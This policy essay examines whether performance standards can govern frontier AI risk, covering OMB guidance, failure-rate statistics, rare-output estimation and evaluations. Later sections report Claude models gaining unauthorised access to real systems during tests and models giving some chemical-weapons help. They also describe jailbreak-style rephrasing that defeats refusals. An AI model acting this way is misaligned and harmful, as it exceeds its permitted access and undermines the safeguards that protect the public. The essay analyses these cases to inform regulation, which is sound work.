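# Performance Standards for Frontier AI When Safety Outcomes Cannot Be Measured

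## The US preference for performance standards and what such a standard requires

A performance standard sets a result that a regulated firm must achieve and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, a manufacturer can meet a limit on the pollutants in car exhaust with any engine, fuel system or filter. A design standard prescribes the means, such as a particular safeguard, material or procedure. A rule requiring every new car to have a certain type of catalytic converter would be a design standard aimed at the same pollution. US federal policy has favoured performance standards for decades, and the White House still instructs agencies to use them where they can.

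Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fits that policy poorly. A regulator would most want to prevent catastrophic outcomes, in which an AI model contributes to mass casualties or comparable large-scale damage. But nobody can observe whether a rule has prevented them until it is too late to act. A model that has caused no disaster may be safe, or it may be dangerous but not yet misused. Developers and government institutes can test a model before release, for example for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but such tests don't measure deaths prevented. Whether the official preference should still apply under these conditions depends partly on how firm it is and partly on what a performance standard needs to work.

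### Circular A-4

The preference appears most fully in Circular A-4, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2003) issued to guide federal agencies in regulatory analysis. In this analysis, an agency estimates the costs and benefits of a planned rule and compares them with those of the alternatives. Agencies must do this under Executive Order 12866, President Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory planning and review. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews agencies' draft rules before publication.

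The 2003 text is in force again. The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023 and a final one that November, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025 (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). In Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), President Trump told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate its predecessor, which OMB does not appear to have replaced since. He also told agencies to name ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, so an agency now has more reason than in 2003 to look for the cheapest form of rule.

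A second order, in February 2025, brought the independent agencies, among them the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under OIRA's review. In a memo that April, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), OMB asked a senior official at each of these agencies to check drafts against Circular A-4 before submitting them. OIRA reviews "significant" actions, which include those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more and those that raise novel legal or policy issues. A federal safety rule for frontier AI would very probably qualify as novel, whatever its economic effect. Rules that pertain to a military or foreign affairs function are exempt, unless they concern procurement or the import or export of non-defence goods, so an agency that framed an AI rule as a defence measure might avoid the process. The process does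 not apply to Congress or the states. Circular A-4 advises federal agencies on how to use whatever discretion a statute leaves them.

In the circular, OMB lists performance standards among the alternatives that agencies should compare, and defines them as requirements that specify outcomes rather than the means of achieving them. It calls them "generally superior" to engineering or design standards because they let firms reach the regulatory objective in the most cost-effective way. It also tells agencies to consider what firms save through this flexibility and what it costs to assure compliance, by monitoring or otherwise. This assurance cost is what firms and the regulator spend to find out whether a firm has met the rule.

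Invented figures show how the weighing goes. Suppose a brickworks and a paper mill must each cut their emissions by the same amount. A prescribed filter would cost the brickworks $1 million and the paper mill $3 million, but the paper mill could get the same cut by changing its fuel for $1.2 million. A design standard that orders the filter costs the two firms $4 million together. A performance standard costs them $2.2 million, which is a saving of $1.8 million. An inspector can confirm in an afternoon that a filter is in place, however, while confirming an emission level takes instruments and repeated visits. Write S for the saving from flexibility, and Aₚ and A_d for the assurance costs of the performance standard and the design standard. The performance standard is the cheaper rule only if

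S > Aₚ − A_d.

With these figures, the performance standard loses its advantage once the extra monitoring costs more than $1.8 million. The comparison also assumes that the monitoring works. If no amount of spending would reveal whether the paper mill had cut its emissions, the two rules would no longer produce equally clean air, and an agency would have to compare their benefits as well as their costs. Frontier AI raises the same difficulty, and OMB's brief guidance leaves it to the agency's judgement.

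### The executive order, Circular A-119 and their legal force

Executive Order 12866 contains an older and shorter version of the preference. In section 1(b)(8), President Clinton told each agency to identify and assess alternative forms of regulation and, "to the extent feasible", to specify performance objectives instead of how firms must behave or comply. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) reports that every later administration has either reaffirmed the order or left it in place. The word "feasible" lets an agency prescribe behaviour instead when it cannot define an objective or check whether firms meet it, and Congress has written comparable exceptions into several statutes.

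OMB's other relevant circular, A-119, concerns technical standards that industry and professional bodies write and that agencies then adopt in regulation or purchasing. In it, OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards to prescriptive ones where they can reasonably use them. A-119 defines a performance standard more strictly than Circular A-4 does, as one that states the required results and the criteria for verifying compliance, but not the methods for achieving those results. Montgomery and her co-authors report a saying often heard in the halls of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." That might just qualify as a performance standard under the wording of Circular A-4, but it does not under A-119, because nobody could tell from it whether an airline had complied.

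None of these texts gives an outsider a right to sue. A president can hold agencies to an executive order, and OIRA can send back a draft that ignores it, but President Clinton wrote into Executive Order 12866 that it creates no right enforceable in court. President Trump put the same disclaimer into the order that restored the 2003 circular. Circular A-4 ranks below an executive order because it is OMB's advice on carrying out the president's instruction. Circular A-119 also states executive policy, but a trade statute adds a heavily qualified legal duty. Under 19 U.S.C. § 2532, which OMB summarises in the 2016 revision of A-119, agencies must base their standards on performance criteria instead of design criteria "when appropriate".

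Courts nevertheless give the preference some force indirectly. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that judges increasingly expect an agency to weigh costs, benefits and policy alternatives unless its statute forbids it. They admit they are not neutral, since Graham ran OIRA when OMB issued Circular A-4 and Noe was his counsellor, but the cases they collect support their argument. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court faulted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to consider cost when it decided whether to regulate. In 2026, a federal court in Texas vacated a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notifications, in part because the commission had not considered less burdensome alternatives. An agency that prescribed safeguards to AI developers without explaining why a performance standard would not suffice could plausibly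 lose on similar grounds. An agency would also have trouble defending a performance standard if it could not explain how anyone would check compliance.

### The economic case and its limits

The argument for performance standards is that firms' circumstances differ, and each firm knows its own plants better than a regulator does. If firms can choose how to meet a target, each will tend to choose the cheapest way, which lowers the total cost. Montgomery and colleagues add that a design standard locks in current technology, while a performance standard rewards a firm that finds something better. They also think design standards invite lobbying, because a rule that names a technology guarantees its sellers a market.

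The best worked case for performance standards is passenger rail. In 2018 the Federal Railroad Administration added performance-based crash requirements to a rulebook that had mostly prescribed how to build trains. It predicted net savings of $438.8 million to $837.8 million, discounted at 3 per cent a year. Most of the predicted savings came from infrastructure, because operators could run newer train designs on existing track instead of building dedicated lines. These forecasts were made before anyone had bought the trains. A performance standard could similarly let AI developers adopt newer safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribed this year's misuse filter could be out of date by next year.

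Evidence that performance standards do better in practice is thin. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a workshop of officials from a dozen US agencies and researchers in economics, engineering, law and political science. Several participants thought performance standards preferable in the vast majority of situations. The organisers looked for systematic studies to support that view by asking the participants, searching the literature and posting to an international mailing list, but found none. Montgomery and colleagues later cited a handful of case studies, which are not especially encouraging. One, of New Zealand's building code, concluded that flexibility without enough accountability had led to worse outcomes. Another found that giving US refiners a choice in how to meet gasoline rules did not reduce ozone pollution.

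The workshop also identified drawbacks to performance standards. A small firm may prefer to be told what to do, because searching for its own method is expensive. A loosely worded target gives inspectors discretion, which firms distrust and many inspectors also dislike. A target can also be so narrow that firms have no choice of method, as when a rule specifies the performance of a single pump. And if a regulator insists on approving the computer simulation a firm uses to demonstrate safety, it may bring back much of the rigidity that the performance standard was meant to remove.

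Of the limits on performance standards, the difficulty of measurement matters most for catastrophic risk. Participants agreed that these standards work well where someone can measure, evaluate and verify actual performance, as with a continuous monitor in a smokestack. For rare and catastrophic events, the regulator has to predict performance instead. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that design standards might be preferable when the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. The risk from frontier AI may be very high, but it is far from settled which safeguards work, or for how long. Prescribing a safeguard also leaves the measurement problem unsolved. Some participants warned that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" over uncertainty, since the safety it delivers may be unknown and even unexamined.

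### Means and ends, micro and macro

Few rules are purely performance standards or purely design standards. Coglianese and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, with firms having less discretion the closer a rule is to a design standard. A railway might have to keep trackside vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, or keep it at least three feet from the track. Both rules state results, but the second leaves much less to argue about and less to decide. Montgomery and colleagues quote a 1988 court opinion, *Wood v. General Motors*, in which the judges saw little difference between requiring that a driver can see in the dark and requiring headlights. They reply that infrared equipment might one day be cheaper than headlights, and only the rule about seeing would allow it.

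Rules also differ in how directly they address the harm that prompted them, which a spectrum of discretion does not show. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, included both differences in a grid in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The grid sorts rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they operate at the micro level, on one contributor to the harm, or at the macro level, on the harm as a whole. A plant that stores explosive gas could face a rule in any of the four cells.

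| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro: one contributor to the harm | Fit a relief valve of a stated type | The tank must hold a stated pressure in a test |
| Macro: the harm as a whole | Run a safety programme that covers the whole plant | Cause no explosion, or pay for the damage |

Most rules called performance standards are micro-ends rules. Regulators judge a manufacturer's compliance with an exhaust limit, for example, by tailpipe emissions rather than by the number of asthma attacks they cause. One workshop participant coined the term "trans-performance standards" for rules aimed at the final objective, such as a river's water quality, rather than at each factory's discharges into it. Regulators usually settle for the intermediate quantity because they can measure it and identify who is responsible for it.

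That works as long as the intermediate quantity has a known relation to the harm. Coglianese and colleagues call this a dose-response relationship and note that regulators sometimes understand it poorly even for ordinary pollutants. Regulators cannot measure AI catastrophe directly, but that alone does not rule out performance standards for frontier AI, since air-pollution rules rarely measure the final harm either. The harder requirement is a proxy measure, something measurable used in place of the outcome, with an established relation to catastrophe.

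### The parts of a working performance standard

Montgomery and colleagues use an account of performance standards from Hemenway's *Performance VS Design Standards* (1980), a report for the National Bureau of Standards. On this account, a performance standard consists of a requirement, which states the rule's aim in words; a criterion, which quantifies that aim; and a test, which shows whether a firm has met both. Montgomery and colleagues also advise agencies to specify what firms must test, how and how often, who carries out the tests, and what penalties apply. These elements can usefully be divided into five parts: the quantity measured, the limit, the measurement method, the test conditions, and the consequence of failing.

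The nitrogen oxides standard for the Volkswagen diesel cars on sale in the United States from 2009 had all five. The quantity was the mass of nitrogen oxides emitted per mile, and the limit was 0.07 grams. The method is to run the car on rollers in a laboratory, collect a diluted sample of its exhaust and pass the sample through a gas analyser. The test conditions cover the room temperature, how long the car stands before a cold start, the fuel and a second-by-second schedule of speeds that the driver has to follow. If the car fails, the EPA can refuse the certificate of conformity that the manufacturer needs to sell the model, and it can seek fines or a recall if problems emerge later.

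Volkswagen's software recognised the laboratory test schedule and turned the emission controls up while the test ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to forty times the limit. The software exploited only one part of the standard, the test conditions, which differed from ordinary driving in ways that a computer could detect. There was nothing wrong with the quantity measured, the limit or the gas analyser.

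Getting all five parts right is slow even for a gas that instruments detect easily. Montgomery and colleagues cite later work by Coglianese on engine emissions, which describes decades of refinement by the EPA and many layers of testing requirements. Engine makers now employ teams of engineers to understand these requirements. All of this work belongs under assurance cost in OMB's comparison.

A performance standard for a young technology tends to leave open how compliance will be measured. The FAA requires that crew on a commercial spacecraft demonstrate an ability to withstand the stresses of space flight well enough that the vehicle will not harm the public. This requirement specifies a result and sensibly allows for the difference between a rocket and a capsule hanging from a balloon, but it does not specify what counts as a demonstration. Montgomery and colleagues ask whether the crew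 member must undergo the actual stresses, how many times, and whether succeeding nine times out of ten is enough or ninety-nine out of a hundred is required. They accept that a regulator may have to wait for a technology to develop before fixing a measure. Until it does, applicants cannot be sure what will satisfy the agency, or that a competitor will face the same test.

### What a frontier AI rule could bind

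A regulator writing a safety rule for frontier AI has five candidates for the thing that the rule binds.

1. Harm itself. The rule would forbid a developer to let its model contribute to a catastrophe, or make the developer pay if it did. This is a macro-ends rule and the most literal application of the official preference. The limit is easy to state, since it is zero. The measurement arrives only after the deaths, and by then the damage may exceed anything the firm could pay.

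2. The calculated probability of harm. A developer would have to show that its estimate of the chance of catastrophe falls below a stated figure, for instance one in a million per year. Coglianese and colleagues place standards of this type, which depend on prediction, apart from those that depend on measurement, and give computer simulations of nuclear plants as their example. The firm has a number to meet, but the number comes out of an analyst's model of how accidents happen.

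3. Test results. A model might have to stay below a set score on a capability evaluation, which tests whether it can do, or help a person do, something dangerous. Or the protections around it might have to hold up in a safeguard evaluation, which tests how well they withstand attempts at misuse. A regulator could write down all five parts of such a standard, and bills pending in Congress would make some testing compulsory, although OMB in Circular A-4 lists mandatory testing systems among ways of informing the public. The weak point is the relation between the score and the harm.

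4. Prescribed safeguards. The rule might order developers to install a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, or to keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy) under a stated level of security. These are design standards. An inspector can see whether the safeguard is there, and may have little idea how much protection it gives.

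5. The developer's risk process. Under management-based regulation a firm must analyse its own risks, plan controls, carry them out and document them. This belongs in the macro-means cell of the National Academies' grid, because it addresses the whole danger without fixing either a result or a particular safeguard. The regulator can read the plan and check that staff follow it. Whether the plan is any good is a separate matter, and the developer will usually know more about that than the regulator does.

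## Why testing and waiting cannot establish the rate of catastrophe

The purest performance standard for frontier AI would only limit how often catastrophe may occur. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance per model-year, where a model-year is one model in service for one year. To check whether a model complies, the regulator could count catastrophes among models in service, or the developer could run tests before release and count failures. Either count may well be zero, and how strongly a zero supports compliance depends on the number of trials.

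### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of a failure in one trial. If the trials are independent and p never changes, the probability of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run suggests that p is small, since a large p would probably have produced a failure by then. By the usual convention, a tester can claim 95% confidence that the true probability is below p once a clean run of that length would have had no more than a 5% chance of happening at p:

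(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p.

Showing with 95% confidence that a probability is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many. For 99% confidence, it takes about 460. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 470 trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence. This works for light bulbs because testers can accept a failure and continue, which they cannot do when the failure is a catastrophe.

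Showing that models meet a limit of 1 catastrophe in 10,000 model-years would take about 30,000 model-years without one. With 20 frontier models in service at a time, that means 1,500 years. After a decade without a catastrophe, the regulator would have 200 model-years, enough to show only that the rate is below 1.5% per model-year, or 150 times the limit. A breach of the limit would probably go unnoticed as well. If all 20 models were ten times as dangerous as the limit allows, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would still be about 82%.

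Tests before release produce trials much faster, because a developer can send a model a million queries and check the responses. If a failure is a response that gives real help to someone building a weapon, a million clean responses show that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people query language models billions of times a day. At one billion queries a day, a perfect score on the million-query test is compatible with 3,000 dangerous responses daily. To support a claim of fewer than one a day, the developer would need about 3 billion clean responses.

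Even a known rate of dangerous responses would not tell us the rate of catastrophe. Most dangerous responses presumably cause no harm, since the person asking still needs materials, skill and persistence. Nobody knows what fraction would end in mass casualties, and we cannot find out by running more test queries.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through this arithmetic for a flight-control program in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, a typical aviation target. At that rate, the program would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. Butler and Finelli add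 that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

They also examined whether a "reliability growth model" could shorten the testing. When programmers repeatedly test a program and fix the bug behind each failure, the failure rate falls, and the model extends that trend to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing, and the prediction would still rest on a trend that nobody had observed at failure rates anywhere near the target.

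Butler and Finelli found one favourable case. If a system rarely receives inputs and a tester can run each one quickly, a short trial can cover a long service life. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, the million years shrink to 16 days. Language models partly fit this description, because a developer can run thousands of test conversations at once. But this speeds up only the testing of responses, not of what people do with them. A plot to make and release a pathogen might take a year or more, and running more computers would not speed it up.

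Testers can also take into account what they know about the design and the team. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined this with Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the prior is very vague and the system has run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). With such a prior, a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for another thousand. A tester who finishes a thousand-hour test believing that the system will probably last a billion hours must have believed something nearly as strong before the test.

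The same happens with the invented limit for AI. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that models carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 or of 1 in 1,000 per model-year. After 20 models have run for a decade without a catastrophe, she should put the probability of the lower figure at about 54%, up from 50%. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other grounds for confidence, including the record of earlier products, the quality of the development process and formal proof, and judged that none could support claims at the level sought in aviation. Prior beliefs are even weaker support for an AI rule, because informed people disagree so widely about the danger that a regulator who relied on them would mostly be choosing whose opinion to enforce.

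### Why frontier AI is harder to test than an aircraft

Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that the program stays the same during testing. They note that if its failure probability changed over time, the tester would need even more data. Developers replace or update frontier models within months, and strictly speaking, a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Adding up 30,000 model-years over fifteen centuries would mean treating every model in that period as identical. This would probably make the newer models look safer than they are, since an older model may have a clean record only because it was too weak to help anyone do serious harm.

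People who want to misuse a model search for its weaknesses, whereas the weather an autopilot flies through is not chosen to expose its bugs. If one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards, a million random test prompts have about a one in a million chance of including such a prompt. But a person who finds one by trial and error can use it repeatedly and post it online for others. The failure rate in service then depends on how many people have seen the post, rather than on how rare the prompt is among random prompts.

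Failures also come in groups. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a prompt that makes one copy fail will tend to work on all of them. Different safeguards can also fail together. A dangerous request disguised as chemistry homework could get past refusal training, an input filter and an output filter for the same reason. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in a thousand, the three combined will therefore miss more than the one in a billion that multiplying their rates gives.

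Butler and Finelli describe a test of the independence assumption in ordinary software. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on the same million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester can easily miss this correlation. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and a pair fails together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. The tester might then assume independence and estimate the joint rate at about one in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too low.

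Finally, test conditions may not resemble use, and small differences matter a great deal with language models. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several models with openly available weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when asked once at its most predictable setting. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per question with the usual randomness on. Rewording mattered even more. The same model had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering a question on how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance of answering the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A developer who tested only the original wording would have had almost no warning of this.

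### Estimating rare failures without seeing them

The zero-failure bound applies when a tester records only whether each trial failed. Several research groups have estimated the rates of rare failures from small samples by also measuring how close each trial came to failing.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can compare the probability that the top 1% of queries reach with the probability that the top 0.1% reach, and extend the trend to the top 0.001%, roughly the worst query among 100,000.

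The mathematics comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = c + k ln n,

where c and k are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest values in the test set and read off Q at the size of the deployment.

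The team, mostly from the AI developer Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is impressive for a behaviour that might not appear in the test at all. Across their tests of the worst query, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. To save computing, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, a rough stand-in for useful help.

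Two assumptions limit how a regulator could use the result. The test queries must come from the same distribution as the queries the deployed model receives, and the trend must continue beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the trend over at most three orders of magnitude. At a billion queries a day, a million test queries fall three orders of magnitude short of one day's traffic and about five and a half short of a year's. To simulate misuse, they had another model write queries from a fixed instruction. The forecasts therefore cover many people trying the same kinds of request but, as they acknowledge, not someone who studies each refusal and changes tactics.

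Measuring elicitation probabilities takes many samples if a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 attempts. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and collect answers from that version. They then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the estimate for the original is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They used this method to estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples.

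The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues tried it on small models, with single questions instead of long conversations. They also forecast the worst risk among unseen questions, and suggest that the same approach could cover the output of a known jailbreaking program (software that searches for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The forecast would then cover some adversaries, but only those who used the program the tester had sampled from.

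*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) addresses the harder problem of inputs that almost never occur. It estimates the probability that an input drawn from a mathematically defined distribution makes the model produce a particular token, a word or fragment of a word. One family of methods again uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token and corrects the estimate for that search. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't have to find such an input. Its best version records the model's activations on n ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which assumes that the two parts vary independently. It then counts how many of the resulting n² artificial records would produce the token.

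Wu and Hilton tested models of one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, on tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model, and used about 4 billion runs to establish the true values. Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation. Wu and Hilton still have hopes for extrapolation because importance sampling relies on a search that can fail completely. For example, a model could be built to misbehave only on an input that no feasible search would find.

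Later research has improved the tools but still uses small models and single tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) report that importance sampling often gives an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because its search finds nothing, while Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tends to guess too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as a one-in-a-billion event might be broken into nine successive one-in-ten steps. It usually scored better when they penalised high and low guesses about equally. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation could score better because it tended to err on the cautious side. A regulator choosing an estimator would therefore be making a policy decision about which mistake is worse. It would be especially dangerous for an official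 to read an estimate of zero as proof of safety.

Adversaries are a large part of the motivation for this line of work, but neither team tested against them. Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to give every possible input, including an attacker's prompt, some chance of appearing. But if that prompt's probability were one in a trillion trillion, an estimate accurate to one in a billion would be too coarse to show whether the model fails on it.

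Only one of these proposals, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), is designed as a regulatory standard. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show statistically that the system's failure rate is below that limit.

1. Take an image that the system classifies correctly and make many small random changes to it.
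2. For each altered image, record how much confidence the system gives to its best wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, transforming the data if necessary.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer would win, even if none did in the sample.
5. Repeat for many images, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

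Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which the calculation came within 1% of the exact answer for a 300-neuron network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. This supports the method for small networks and moderate probabilities, but an error far smaller than 1% could still far exceed a limit of one in a billion. The bell curve also often fails to fit when the system is a language model and the changes are typing errors. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no longer holds, and recommend narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits.

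The sampling margin creates a difficulty of its own. Levy and Perl's worked example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion, certified with 99% confidence. For the margin they use Hoeffding's inequality, a very general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the truth. For a limit δ and an accepted error probability α, it requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

samples, which here comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a billion samples a day, collecting them would take some six million years. The plain zero-failure bound would need 4.6 billion clean trials for the same claim. The difference arises because δ is squared in Hoeffding's formula. Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the inequality is conservative.

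Levy and Perl's certificate doesn't cover malicious attacks or inputs outside the agreed range, and the developer has to renew it after every material update. These exclusions may be acceptable for a braking camera, since a regulator can list the kinds of glare and lens damage it will meet. But anyone can ask a general-purpose model about anything, so the same exclusions leave out most of what a regulator fears. Dividing the tasks between a public body and engineers is still useful, because the public body has to state how much risk it accepts before the engineers measure anything.

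### Waiting for harm and punishing it

A government could skip advance measurement, leave developers alone and make them pay if a catastrophe occurs. The regulator would not need to estimate any probability, and developers would have a reason to find the dangers themselves. This works only if the harm becomes visible while someone can still limit it, and if whoever caused it can pay. New Zealand's experience with its building code shows how both conditions can fail even for ordinary damage.

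In 1991, New Zealand replaced a patchwork of building rules with a performance-based code. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) recounts how the new Building Act set broad objectives such as health and safety and left the methods to builders. Local councils or private certifiers confirmed compliance, and the Act did not require inspections during construction. Builders adopted cheaper designs, including a seamless exterior cladding that resembled stucco. Signs of leaking appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem did not become a national crisis until 2002 and 2003. By then, reports put the number of affected homes as high as 18,000.

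Holding people responsible at that stage worked badly. Several large building firms in the Auckland area went into receivership because they expected repair costs they could not meet. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, which put many out of business because the law required them to carry insurance. Owners sued local councils instead, and the central government set up a service to mediate their claims. The case is weaker evidence on whether the threat of punishment deters carelessness, since the Act gave owners little specific protection and largely left buyers to look after themselves. Stronger liability might have made builders more careful.

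May does not blame performance standards themselves. Similar cladding failed in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the rules were more prescriptive. Vancouver's authorities suspended its use until Canada had updated its code, while in New Zealand the problem was left to get worse. Official inquiries there found that the code had no objective for providing shelter and too little detail about keeping out moisture. Councils and certifiers could not judge whether unfamiliar designs would perform, and builders could choose a lenient one. Both of the main inquiries still supported keeping the performance-based approach.

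New Zealand had several years to act after the damp became visible, and it could later count the damaged homes and repair many of them. Smaller incidents might warn a regulator who waits for an AI catastrophe, but the first clear evidence could also be an engineered epidemic.

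## Capability and safeguard evaluations as substitutes for the outcome

A regulator that cannot observe the rate of catastrophe can still set requirements for what testers observe before release. A rule might require a model to score below 40% on a test of virology troubleshooting, or require its safeguards to withstand 200 hours of attack by a skilled team. Developers already run both kinds of test, so this is the most likely form for a frontier AI performance standard. Whether it would protect anyone depends on how well the test results predict harm. A model with a high virology score would contribute to harm only if it can do the real task, its ability helps someone malicious or careless, that person attempts something dangerous, and the attempt succeeds.

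### What each test has to bound

A capability evaluation used as a safety limit has to set an upper bound on what a model can do, but an ordinary score shows only that the model did at least this well for this tester. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, tools and setting. A determined user will vary all of these by rephrasing requests and connecting the model to other software, and will keep the best of many answers.

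Upper bounds on AI models' abilities are becoming hard to obtain. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities without building harder tasks. It relied instead on the trend from earlier models and judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. For the next version, in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That may well be the best way to form an estimate, but a legal limit based on it would apply to an expert's judgement, formed mostly from evidence supplied by the regulated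 firm.

A safeguard evaluation has to bound the hours, skill or money an attacker needs. The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks is a poor substitute, because an attacker needs only one way through. It also matters which conversations the safeguard covers. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, to stop its models helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Even a perfect score in a test of the classifiers would not have revealed this gap.

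A behaviour evaluation examines what a model does when it has an opportunity to cause harm, and it has to bound the worst case, so averages are almost useless. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, but this rate is of little use to a regulator because most of those transcripts presumably gave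 the model no chance to break into anything.

The worst case also depends on where testers look. In February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 was already in public use, Anthropic reported that new tests had found it and Claude Opus 4.6 more open to misuse in some settings where the model operates a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons.

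Averages are misleading in safeguard and capability evaluations too. Suppose a safeguard blocks 97% of dangerous requests and attempts succeed or fail independently. Someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of getting through at least once. A regulator should therefore ask how often the safeguard blocks every attempt in a long series. A capability evaluation should score the best of many attempts, since a person seeking dangerous help needs only one good answer.

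### Whether a high score means real help

An uplift trial compares people who use AI on a task with people who don't, to test whether a model's abilities improve its users' performance. Such trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one developer out of seven, Anthropic, as having run one. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the internet alone and some with a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Groups of that size can reveal only very large effects, and the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

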